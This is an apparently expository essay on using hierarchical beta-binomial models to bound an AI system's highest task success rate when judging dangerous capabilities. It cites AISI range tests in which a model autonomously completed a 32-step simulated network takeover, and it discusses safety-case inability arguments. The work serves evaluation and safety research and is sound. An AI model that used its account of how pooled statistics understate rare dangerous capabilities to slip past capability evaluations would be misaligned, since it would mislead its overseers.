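# Hierarchical beta-binomial models and shrinkage when bounding an AI system's highest task success rate

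## The question: how high could the success rate on any one task be?

A hierarchical beta-binomial model describes success counts on many related tasks. Each task has its own unknown probability of success, and the model treats those probabilities as draws from one shared distribution, so a result on any task also changes the estimates for the others. Evaluators of AI systems use such models partly because attempts are expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports about ten attempts per task for each AI system on a benchmark of multi-step tasks and cites token costs as the reason.

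If an AI system fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate on that task could still be well above zero. Sharing evidence across tasks tightens the bound on each one, which helps if the tasks are alike. But if the system can do one task that is unlike the rest, its failures on the others make the estimate for that task too low. Whether this error is acceptable depends on which success rate the safety claim is about, such as the average across tasks or the highest on any one task.

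### Why the average is the wrong number

The claim is usually an inability claim, meaning that the AI system could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard argument. A red team lists strategies that would lead to an unacceptable outcome, designs proxy tasks that the AI system would need to be able to complete to carry out those strategies, and shows that it cannot complete them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators then turn the runs on each task into a probability that the AI system can solve it. Problems start at the next step it describes, where evaluators combine those probabilities into one overall figure.

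*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system from Anthropic, on two simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished the other network, "Cooling Tower". AISI concluded from The Last Ones alone, without averaging the two results, that the system can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. If there were eighteen more tasks like Cooling Tower, and the system failed ten times on every task except The Last Ones, its overall success rate would drop to 3 in 200, or 1.5%, but it would be just as dangerous.

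Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set their thresholds on the combined score over a suite of hacking exercises, which is reasonable if the exercises are interchangeable samples of one skill. They acknowledge that their argument could fail because combined scores may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability. If each task is itself a route to harm, one solvable task is enough to defeat a claim that the system is safe. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test detects, because evaluators want to catch a dangerous capability as early as possible.

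The quantity to bound is the highest task rate, which is the largest true success rate among a stated set of tasks. The task with that rate is called the hardest-hit task, and nobody knows in advance which task it is.

### Attempts, the binomial distribution and upper limits

The task success rate is the true probability that one attempt by the AI system succeeds on a given task. It depends on the whole test set-up as well as the AI system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule can change an observed rate while the AI system stays the same. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving up to its budget of 100 million tokens, and expected more progress with a larger budget. A new version of a system also needs its own test. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly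 in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's report from the following month that a newer checkpoint had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x attempts succeed. An AI system with a task success rate of 0.3 fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, about 0.028. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If one broken tool causes all ten failures, they provide about as much evidence as a single failure.

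A problem that an AI system has never solved may still have a small positive success rate, however many attempts have failed. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that success counts therefore give no useful upper bound on the share of problems the system could ever solve. The counts do give an upper limit on each problem's success rate. A one-sided 95% upper limit is calculated from the count by a rule that ensures that, whatever the true rate is, the limit falls below it in at most 5% of repetitions of the test.

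The usual exact rule is the Clopper–Pearson limit. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines it as the value of p at which the observed number of successes or a lower one would have a probability of exactly 5%. The limit falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has a probability under 5%, so this happens less than 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same proof to bound the error rate of AI judges. With no successes in n attempts, the equation is (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. For ten attempts it is 0.259.

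The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is often wider than necessary, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes. But the textbook normal approximation is useless here, because its width depends on the observed success rate and is zero when all ten attempts fail.

### The beta distribution, prior and posterior

The other way to get a limit is Bayesian. The analyst describes what is known about p before the test with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the counts to get the posterior. The convenient prior for a success rate is the beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has density proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) and mean α/(α + β). The binomial probability of x successes in n attempts is proportional to p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x), so multiplying it by the prior density adds the exponents and turns a Beta(α, β) prior into a Beta(α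 + x, β + n − x) posterior. The parameters α and β act like successes and failures from earlier attempts.

With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), ten failures give a Beta(1, 11) posterior, whose 95% point is 0.238. This is close to the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.259 because that limit is also a beta quantile, the 95% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x), as Thulin shows. The choice between the two approaches hardly matters for one task with a flat prior, but it matters much more once the prior for one task depends on the results of the others.

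### Three data sets and two extreme analyses

The comparison uses three invented data sets, each with 20 tasks and 10 attempts per task. In all three, 19 tasks have no successes. The remaining task, T, has three successes in data set A (the same count as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones), one in data set B and none in data set C.

An evaluator can analyse them in two extreme ways. No pooling estimates each task alone, from its own ten attempts. Complete pooling treats all twenty tasks as having one rate, so the evaluation becomes a single binomial experiment with 200 attempts. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives these 95% upper limits:

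| Data set | Successes on task T | Successes overall | No pooling: limit for task T | Complete pooling: limit for the common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | 3 of 200 | 0.607 | 0.0383 |
| B | 1 of 10 | 1 of 200 | 0.394 | 0.0235 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 of 200 | 0.259 | 0.0149 |

Without pooling, each of the other nineteen tasks has a limit of 0.259 in all three data sets. More attempts would lower that limit, but slowly. Kaur calculates that at a true rate of 1%, it takes 299 trials for the chance of seeing no events to fall below 5%. To get all twenty tasks under a limit of 1% this way, an evaluator would need 5,980 attempts with no successes, compared with the 200 attempts in data set C.

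### Why the largest limit needs no correction

A bound on the highest task success rate doesn't need a correction for the number of tasks, even when it is based on twenty limits that can each fail 5% of the time.

Let p₁, …, p₂₀ be the true task success rates and U₁, …, U₂₀ their single-task 95% upper limits. Let h be the task with the highest true rate. The largest of the twenty limits is at least U_h, so it can fall below p_h only if U_h does too. This happens with probability at most 5%, because U_h is a 95% upper limit for p_h. The largest single-task limit is therefore a valid 95% upper limit for the highest task rate.

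The evaluator doesn't need to know which task is h. The true rates determine h before the first attempt, so the data play no part in selecting it, and the proof would work the same for two thousand tasks. Attempts on the same task must be independent of each other, but the tasks need not be. The idea is an old one in clinical trial statistics, where it is called the intersection-union principle. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (Li, Fan and Yang, 2026) credits it to Berger (1982) and applies it in the opposite direction. To show that a treatment helps under every reasonable ranking of the outcomes, the paper reports the smallest of the separate lower limits, with no adjustment.

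The 95% limits on the highest task rate for the three data sets are therefore 0.607, 0.394 and 0.259, from the no-pooling column.

How cautious these limits are depends on the true rates. If all twenty tasks have a rate of 0.26, the largest limit falls below 0.26 only when every task records ten failures, which essentially never happens. If task T has a rate of 0.26 and the AI system cannot solve any of the others, the limit is too low whenever T records ten failures, which has probability 0.74^10, or 4.9%. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of a test with a permitted error rate of 2.5%. The test erred in 2.3% to 2.5% of runs when a single effect fell just short, and in under 1% when all six effects were on the boundary. The extra caution disappears in the case that worries evaluators of dangerous capabilities, where a single task is solvable and many others are out of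 reach. Any method that gives a tighter limit would need an additional assumption to justify it.

The result covers only the claim it states. In data set A, an evaluator might set task T aside and say that none of the never-solved tasks has a success rate above 0.259. That claim needs a correction because the evaluator chose the tasks by their results. If all twenty rates were 0.26, there would be a 64% chance that at least one task would record ten failures and wrongly be given the 0.259 limit. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. Their simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the total number of items, and they warn that the guarantee no longer holds if one divides by only the number of unseen items. Applied exactly to twenty tasks with ten attempts each, the remedy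 raises the limit for the never-solved tasks from 0.259 to 0.451.

### What separates 0.259 from 0.015

Data set C contains 200 failures and no successes. The upper limit on the highest task success rate is 0.259 with no pooling and 0.015, about seventeen times lower, with complete pooling. The difference comes entirely from the assumption, made in complete pooling, that the twenty tasks share one rate. In ten tries at the task with the highest rate, the probability of at least one success would be 95% if the rate were at the first limit and 14% if it were at the second.

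If that assumption is wrong, the pooled limit can fall below the true highest rate whatever the outcome of the evaluation. Suppose task T has a true rate of 0.2 and all the others have a rate of zero. Even if the AI system solved T in all ten attempts, the pooled limit would be below 0.09. Complete pooling bounds the average rate in such a case, here 0.01, and its interval has the wrong width even for that. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that in repeated code evaluations the pooled binomial interval was about twice as wide as needed for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

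Other assumptions can increase the number of attempts a record of failures covers by just as much. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones and ten failures at each, and ask how many attempts an AI system could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the system back to the start, but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

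The counts are sometimes evidence against complete pooling. In data set A, all three successes in 200 attempts fell on one task, which would happen with probability 0.0018, about 1 in 550, if every task had the same rate. Data sets B and C allow no such test, because one has a single success and the other has none, so neither can show clustering. The evidence about how similar the tasks are is therefore weakest when there are few or no successes, which is also when an evaluator is most likely to want the tighter bound. Partial pooling is an attempt to estimate this similarity from the counts, instead of fixing it in advance at either extreme, and the estimate determines how much the tasks inform each other.

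## The beta-binomial model and how it pools evidence across tasks

The beta-binomial model uses two numbers, α and β, to describe how alike the tasks are. Given these, a short formula gives how far each task's estimate moves toward the average.

### The two levels

At the lower level, the number of successes s_i in n_i attempts at task i is binomial, with the task's own success rate p_i:

s_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

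The upper level is the shared distribution from which the rates are independently drawn. It is a beta distribution, called the population distribution:

p_i ~ Beta(α, β)

Nobody observes p_i, only the count. To get the probability of a count from α and β alone, one averages the binomial probability over every value p_i could take. The result is the beta-binomial distribution:

P(s | α, β) = C(n, s) · B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

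Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a whole data set is the product of one such factor per task, and the number of attempts can differ from task to task. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use this to make more attempts at the hardest problems. They also note that the lower level's assumption of independent attempts does not hold if an AI system reflects on its failures or repairs its code using error messages from the last try.

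If α and β are known, the population distribution is the prior for each task, and the posterior after s successes in n attempts is Beta(α + s, β + n − s), as before.

### The weight on a task's own result

The mean of that posterior is a weighted average of the task's observed rate and the population mean:

(α + s) / (α + β + n) = w · (s/n) + (1 − w) · α/(α + β), where w = n / (n + α + β)

The sum α + β, called the concentration, acts like a number of extra attempts that the model adds to every task's record, with a success rate equal to the population mean. For a given mean μ, the variance of the population distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), so a high concentration means that the tasks have similar success rates. It also means strong shrinkage, which is the movement of a task's estimate from its observed rate toward the population mean.

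If the population mean is 0.015, the overall success rate in data set A, the concentration determines the estimates as follows:

| Concentration | Weight on the task's own rate | Estimate for task T | Estimate for each other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.253 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.041 | 0.014 |

The formula above is a special case of one in Morris (1983). *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* gives the weight on the average as V/(V + A), where V is the variance of one estimate due to chance and A is the variance of the true values. For beta-distributed rates, V/A equals (α + β)/n, which gives the weight above. The concentration α + β therefore measures chance variation within a task relative to real differences between tasks.

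Morris also proves that if the mean and variance of the population distribution are right, the beta-based estimate has the same expected squared error whatever the distribution's true shape. This makes the beta shape seem fairly safe for getting good estimates on average over many tasks, but the result doesn't extend to upper limits or to any one exceptional task.

### Learning α and β from the counts

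Maximum likelihood chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, fit the model this way to AI systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Fitting a beta distribution directly to the observed rates s/n has two problems. Those rates reflect luck as well as real differences, and a task that the AI system never solved has an observed rate of exactly zero, where a beta density is usually either zero or infinite. Kazdan and colleagues examined an earlier method that avoided the second problem by sorting observed rates into bins, and found that it put too much weight on low rates.

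For data set A, maximum likelihood gives α ≈ 0.025 and β ≈ 1.84, a concentration of about 1.9. The weight on a task's own rate is then 0.84, and the estimate for task T is 0.25. The fitted concentration is low because the three successes on one task are evidence that success rates differ a lot between tasks.

The method of moments estimates the concentration with less computation. It takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the part expected from chance. In data set A, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0045, of which chance accounts for 0.0012. The remaining 0.0033 corresponds to a concentration of about 3.4, which is somewhat higher than the maximum likelihood estimate but still low.

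Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied this method to 16 AI systems that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. They report a median intraclass correlation of 0.74 across the 14 systems they judged comparable. This correlation is the share of the variance in single-run outcomes that comes from differences between problems. Under a beta population distribution it equals 1/(α + β + 1), so 0.74 implies a concentration of about 0.34, and five runs on a problem would get a weight of 0.94. They warn that the fitted values are sensitive when α and β are this small.

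Both methods go wrong on the other two data sets. In data set B, which has a single success, the variance of the observed rates is 0.0005, and chance accounts for all of it, leaving none for differences between tasks. The likelihood also keeps rising as the concentration grows, so both methods end up at complete pooling. In data set C, which has no successes, the best-fitting population mean is zero, and at that mean every concentration fits equally well.

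### What empirical Bayes leaves out

Empirical Bayes estimates the population distribution from the data and then treats it as known. This does little harm when there are many tasks and plenty of successes. Herbert Robbins introduced the term in the 1950s, though Morris credits Corrado Gini with solving a binomial version in 1911.

On data set B, the fitted population distribution has no spread, so every task gets a rate of 0.005 with no uncertainty, and the 95% upper limit is also 0.005. Even complete pooling gave a higher limit, 0.0235, because it allowed for error in the common rate. On data set C, the same method gives an upper limit of zero after 200 failures.

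The likelihood doesn't support this much certainty. In data set B, a concentration of 2, with its best-fitting mean, has 45% of the likelihood of an infinite concentration. In data set A, the best fit, with a concentration of 1.9, has about 110 times the likelihood of complete pooling. But a concentration of 20 has about a quarter of the likelihood of 1.9, and using 20 instead of 1.9 lowers the estimate for task T from 0.25 to 0.10.

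Lin and colleagues, who use the shortcut, acknowledge that their intervals leave out the extra variability from estimating α and β. Morris also points out a bias. When the data are normally distributed, inserting an estimate of A into V/(V + A) tends to produce too much shrinkage. His correction would reduce the shrinkage by about a tenth for twenty tasks, but it would not remove the uncertainty about how much to shrink.

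A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on α and β themselves, the hyperprior, and updates it with the counts from all the tasks. Each task's posterior is then an average over the values of α and β that are still plausible:

p(p_i | all counts) = ∫∫ Beta(p_i; α + s_i, β + n_i − s_i) · p(α, β | all counts) dα dβ

Each task's results inform the population parameters, which in turn constrain the estimate for each task. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) describes the same relationship for machine-learning classifiers compared on many data sets, with data sets in place of tasks.

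A case study by the developers of Stan, a language for fitting Bayesian models, shows how uncertain the concentration can be. It models the batting records of 18 baseball players with 45 at-bats each, using a hyperprior that is uniform on the population mean and proportional to c^(−2.5) on the concentration c, for c above 1. After 810 at-bats, the 80% interval for the concentration still runs from about 25 to over 200, so the weight on a player's own record could be anywhere from 64% to less than 20%. The hyperprior has more influence when the data contain one success or none than it does here, with 215 hits.

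A hyperprior can also be too vague. Analysts sometimes use an improper one, whose total probability is infinite, and rely on the data to make the posterior proper. *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (Tak and Morris, 2015) shows that whether this works can depend on the data, and that several researchers had published results from improper posteriors without realising it. For example, data set C gives an improper posterior under a hyperprior proportional to 1/α, because its likelihood approaches 1 as α approaches zero, which leaves an infinite amount of probability near zero. A single success on any task would make the likelihood approach zero there instead, which removes that particular problem.

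### The logit-normal alternative

The main rival to the beta distribution is a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The logit-normal random-effects model keeps the binomial lower level and replaces the upper one with

log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) ~ Normal(m, σ²)

The standard deviation σ replaces the concentration, and σ = 0 means complete pooling. The posterior has no simple formula, so the analyst needs numerical methods. But the analyst can easily add further effects, such as task type or available tools.

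The tails are where the two distributions differ most. Near zero, the beta density behaves like p^(α − 1), which shoots up when α is below 1. The logit-normal density falls to zero there faster than any power of p. For a comparison, take a beta distribution with a mean of 0.015 and a concentration of 20, and a logit-normal with the same mean and variance (m ≈ −5.0, σ ≈ 1.33):

| Share of tasks with a success rate | Beta | Logit-normal |
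|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 0.08% |
| above 0.2 | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| above 0.3 | 0.008% | 0.09% |

At this mean and variance, the beta distribution includes many tasks that are practically impossible for the AI system. The logit-normal includes almost none of these, but about eleven times as many tasks with a success rate above 0.3. An evaluator looking for one solvable task among many hopeless ones would want a distribution with both features, and neither has both.

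The logit-normal does not always shrink high results less. In the Stan baseball example it shrank them more, with the players' estimated averages running from 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 under the beta distribution. But the two analyses used different hyperpriors, and the one on σ favoured small values, so the example can't isolate the effect of the tails.

### When tasks can share a population distribution

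Both models assume that a single population distribution can serve for all the tasks. The condition for this is exchangeability, the judgement that nothing known before the results distinguishes one task's rate from another's. Formally, for any number N of tasks and any reordering σ of their labels,

(p_1, …, p_N) has the same joint distribution as (p_σ(1), …, p_σ(N))

An evaluator who accepts this must consider "task 3 has a rate of 0.4 and task 8 a rate of zero" exactly as probable as the same two rates swapped. The rates can be very different, as long as the evaluator has no idea which task has which rate.

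Lin and colleagues build on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that connects this judgement to the two-level model. If a sequence is infinitely exchangeable, meaning that the condition holds for every N, its members behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. The theorem justifies assuming a population distribution and putting a prior on it, but it doesn't justify assuming that the distribution is a beta.

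Infinite exchangeability, unlike exchangeability among a finite set of tasks, also excludes negative correlations, as Lin and colleagues note. Suppose an evaluator knows that exactly one of twenty tasks is solvable, but not which. The tasks are exchangeable, yet finding the solvable one would prove the other 19 unsolvable, so success rates on different tasks are negatively correlated. In the beta-binomial model, which assumes infinite exchangeability, a success on one task can only make success on the others look more likely or leave it unchanged.

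The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, states that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability." Evaluators of AI systems rarely know so little about their tasks, because they usually wrote them or chose them for their difficulty.

An AI system might solve each of ten routine tasks in eight of ten attempts and fail all ten attempts at each of ten expert tasks. Before the test, the evaluator would not have agreed to swap the labels of a routine task and an expert task, so the twenty tasks are not exchangeable. If the evaluator pools them anyway, the method of moments gives a population mean of 0.4 and a concentration of 0.5. The expected success rate on a new expert task would then be 0.4, despite 100 failures in 100 attempts at the existing ones. Each routine task's estimate would also put a weight of 0.95 on that task's own record,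 so the other routine tasks would hardly affect it, even though their results are identical.

The remedy is to give the model what the evaluator knows. The beta-binomial-logit model that Tak and Morris study lets the population mean depend on task covariates, which are facts recorded about each task. With x_i = 1 for an expert task and 0 for a routine one, and c for the concentration, the upper level becomes

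log(μ_i/(1 − μ_i)) = γ₀ + γ₁ · x_i

p_i ~ Beta(c · μ_i, c · (1 − μ_i))

Each task's estimated success rate now shrinks toward the mean of its own group, and the evaluator only has to assume that tasks within a group are exchangeable. The concentration measures how alike tasks are within groups. Grouping loses some information, because the expert group, like data set C, has no successes from which to learn how much its tasks differ.

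Real task sets do have such structure. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten AI systems search source code for 95 known security vulnerabilities, with four passes each. Given a short briefing on the code, the median system found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript code, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Programming language explained more than twice as much of the variation in difficulty as the type of vulnerability did. An analyst who pooled all 95 would be ignoring the programming language, which was known before the first pass.

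Groups can also be too coarse. Lin and colleagues treat MMLU subjects as exchangeable within four broad domains. To check this, they randomly split each subject's questions in half 500 times and correlated the two sets of scores within each domain. The average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so the differences between subjects are stable. That supports giving each subject its own rate, but it doesn't prove exchangeability. Lin and colleagues note that college biology and college mathematics share a domain but require different skills.

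Evaluators have to group tasks using information available before the results. An evaluator who gave task T in data set A its own group because it had three successes would again be choosing tasks by their results.

### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than a binomial distribution with a single rate allows. So far, the extra variation has come from differences between tasks. Some studies of AI systems use the same beta-binomial formula to model extra variation between repeated runs of one task.

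Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, start from the Rasch model, a standard model of exam results in which the log-odds of success depend on the ability of the test-taker minus the difficulty of the task. They add a concentration parameter κ for overdispersion. Simecek and colleagues use the same construction. For AI system i and task j,

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = a + θ_i − δ_j

s_ij ~ BetaBinomial(n_ij, κ · p_ij, κ · (1 − p_ij))

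The difficulties δ_j now account for differences between tasks, and κ determines the correlation between two runs of the same system on the same task, which is 1/(κ + 1). When κ is small, the runs therefore tend to succeed together or fail together. *HoF-Bench* at one point describes a small κ as meaning that runs agree less than independent coin flips would, but this contradicts the equations.

In *HoF-Bench*, the extra parameter raised the model's expected log predictive density, a measure of how well it predicts held-out results, by 155 (standard error 21). Buran and Čadek found a marked improvement on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. The ranking of the AI systems hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

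An evaluator who confuses the two concentrations would reach the wrong conclusion, because they affect the weight of a single task's record in opposite ways. When the concentration between tasks is low, a task's own ten attempts should get most of the weight, but when κ within a task is low, those attempts partly repeat one another and provide less evidence than ten independent attempts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models an AI system's repeated judgments of the same item, uses the conversion κ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 gives κ = 9, which raises the 95% upper limit on a task's average success rate after ten failures from 0.259 to 0.367, before any pooling.

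One batch of runs per task can't separate the two causes. The beta-binomial formula for s_ij is the same as if each pairing of system and task had drawn its own success rate from a beta distribution around the Rasch prediction, with independent runs at that rate. The drawn rate could reflect something lasting, such as one system's particular skill with one vulnerability, or something temporary, such as a server fault that afternoon. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of a problem in a single batch job, and they say that their checks could not detect a coupling that stayed constant across the runs. To tell the two causes apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the same task in several separate sessions and see whether its success rate changes between sessions.

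## What pooled analyses of AI evaluations estimate, and the spread of task rates they find

Evaluators of AI systems pool results across tasks, but nearly always to estimate the average success rate. Their data also show how much that rate varies from task to task, and the highest task rate depends far more on this variation than on the average.

### HiBayES: averages from few attempts

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues argue for partial pooling because it keeps estimates stable even when samples are small. Conventional error bars and t-tests assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, which as a rule of thumb requires 20 to 30 results per evaluation. Agentic tests, in which an AI system works through many steps using tools, often produce fewer than 20.

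They want to know whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, such as 25% correct answers on a benchmark, and they point out that a score of 24.9% or 25.1% alone can't settle it. This sounds close to an inability claim, but the number they compare with the threshold is an average over the benchmark. An AI system scores 25% if it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the others, or if it solves every task a quarter of the time.

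The first worked example estimates the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from June 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It uses a logit-normal model, with the two domains in place of tasks. The model gives an average success rate of 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning, and an overall rate midway between them. Averaging all the answers would give about 0.78, because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. The second example compares two AI systems across benchmarks, and the third measures how reasoning effort and task difficulty affect four systems. All three examples report averages or differences between averages, and none gives an upper limit on the success rate for the task the AI system does best.

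The first example's prior is a poor fit for an evaluator with only ten attempts per task. That prior gives the standard deviation between domains, on the log-odds scale, a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. The two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart on that scale, but the example had thousands of answers per domain, enough to override the prior. With ten attempts per task and a standard deviation of 0.2, a task's own record would get less than 10% of the weight, which is close to complete pooling.

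### A biology trial with few successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also pooled because they had little data. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, these tasks model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

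The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059).

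They then fitted several Bayesian regression models to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They chose among the models by cross-validation, which measures how well each one predicts data left out of the fit. The chosen model gives each participant a separate skill level and partially pools the tasks. It estimates that access to AI systems multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

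Hong and colleagues calculated this interval by simulating new participants and new tasks from the fitted model, so it is meant to cover untested tasks. But its upper end applies to one typical task, and the largest effect among several new tasks could easily be higher. The upper end also limits only the ratio between two groups' success rates, not how high either rate could be. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

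They also checked how much the choice of statistical model mattered. The pooled estimate was similar under all the models they considered, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. An evaluator who wants to bound the highest task rate needs those individual estimates, and cross-validation does little to guard against errors in them, because it favors models that predict well on average over all the data.

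The trial also shows how a test's design can break exchangeability. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the success rate for virus production could not be higher than the rate for cell culture. Anyone who knew this rule could not treat the two task labels as interchangeable.

### Reliability scores and other averages

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, avoid choosing a population distribution. They assume only that task success rates are independent draws from some distribution with mean μ and variance τ². For M tasks with N attempts each, the average observed rate then has variance

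(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

More attempts per task reduce the second term but not the first, which only more tasks can reduce. Besides the mean success rate, Milletarì and Kundu study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. They average each score over tasks and acknowledge that this obscures differences between tasks.

The mean and variance of task success rates barely constrain the highest rate. For data set A, the method of moments gave a mean of 0.015 and a variance of 0.0033. These values fit equally well with a population in which 6% of tasks have a success rate of 0.24 and the rest have a rate of 0, and with one in which 0.4% of tasks have a rate of 0.9 and the rest have a rate of about 0.011.

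Other proposed hierarchical models also estimate averages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends one for pass@k because evaluators want the average probability of answering a question chosen at random from the data set. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical beta-binomial model for scores combined across tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to a maximum by estimating the quality of the best candidates in a pool of 100, but those candidates compete on the same task.

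### Success rates pile up at 0 and 1

In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, an average of 79.7% of the problems had five identical results, either all passes or all failures, with a range of 64.6% to 94.9% across the 16 AI systems. GPT-4.1 had an average success rate of about 0.6. If it had the same rate on every problem, only about 9% of problems would give five identical results.

In the fitted beta distributions, α ranges from 0.01 to 0.56 and β from 0.03 to 0.24. Because both parameters are below 1, the densities are U-shaped, with most of the probability near 0 and 1. The fit for GPT-4.1 has α = 0.17 and β = 0.11, which puts 49% of problems above a success rate of 0.9, 28% below 0.1, and 23% in between.

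Lamberti (2026) found the same pattern with more repetitions in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*. Seven AI systems edited flawed scripts on 36 tasks, with instructions in two formats, and repeated each of the 504 combinations of system, task and format 13 times. In 81.9% of the combinations, either every run was correct or none was.

Lamberti could not fit the usual logistic model to these results, so he used a linear model instead. If all 13 runs of a task succeed, the likelihood keeps rising as the task's log-odds increase, so there is no finite best estimate. A prior on the log-odds would give a finite estimate, but it would largely determine how close the estimated success rate is to 0 or 1.

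In the third HiBayES example, AI systems attempted agentic tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Success rates across tasks had two peaks because the systems solved some tasks every time and others never. Luettgau and colleagues found that the beta-binomial model did better than the plain binomial on WAIC, a criterion that estimates how well a model would predict new data.

Part of the pattern comes from the test settings. Zhou and colleagues ran the AI systems at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for output randomness, and note that the variation between runs would almost disappear at a temperature near zero. Their benchmark also had few problems of medium difficulty.

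A system can also score zero for reasons other than inability. On Lamberti's larger files, gemma3 returned the whole script in every run of the main experiment when the instructions asked for separate edits, so it failed whether or not it had found the flaw. Qwen2.5-coder made correct edits in 93.6% of runs on the 18 larger tasks when each comment quoted the flawed line, but it made no correct edits when the comments quoted a line a short distance away. An evaluator who had tested only the second version would have recorded only failures on tasks that the system could usually do.

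### What the same average can hide

An AI system with a low average success rate is bad at every task if its rates are similar across tasks, but if they cluster near 0 and 1, it can usually do a few tasks reliably and the rest hardly at all. The table shows the difference for beta distributions with a mean of 0.015, the overall success rate in data set A. The first concentration, 0.34, corresponds to the median correlation in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

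| Concentration | Share of tasks with a rate above 0.5 | Chance that at least one of 20 tasks has a rate above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.4% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

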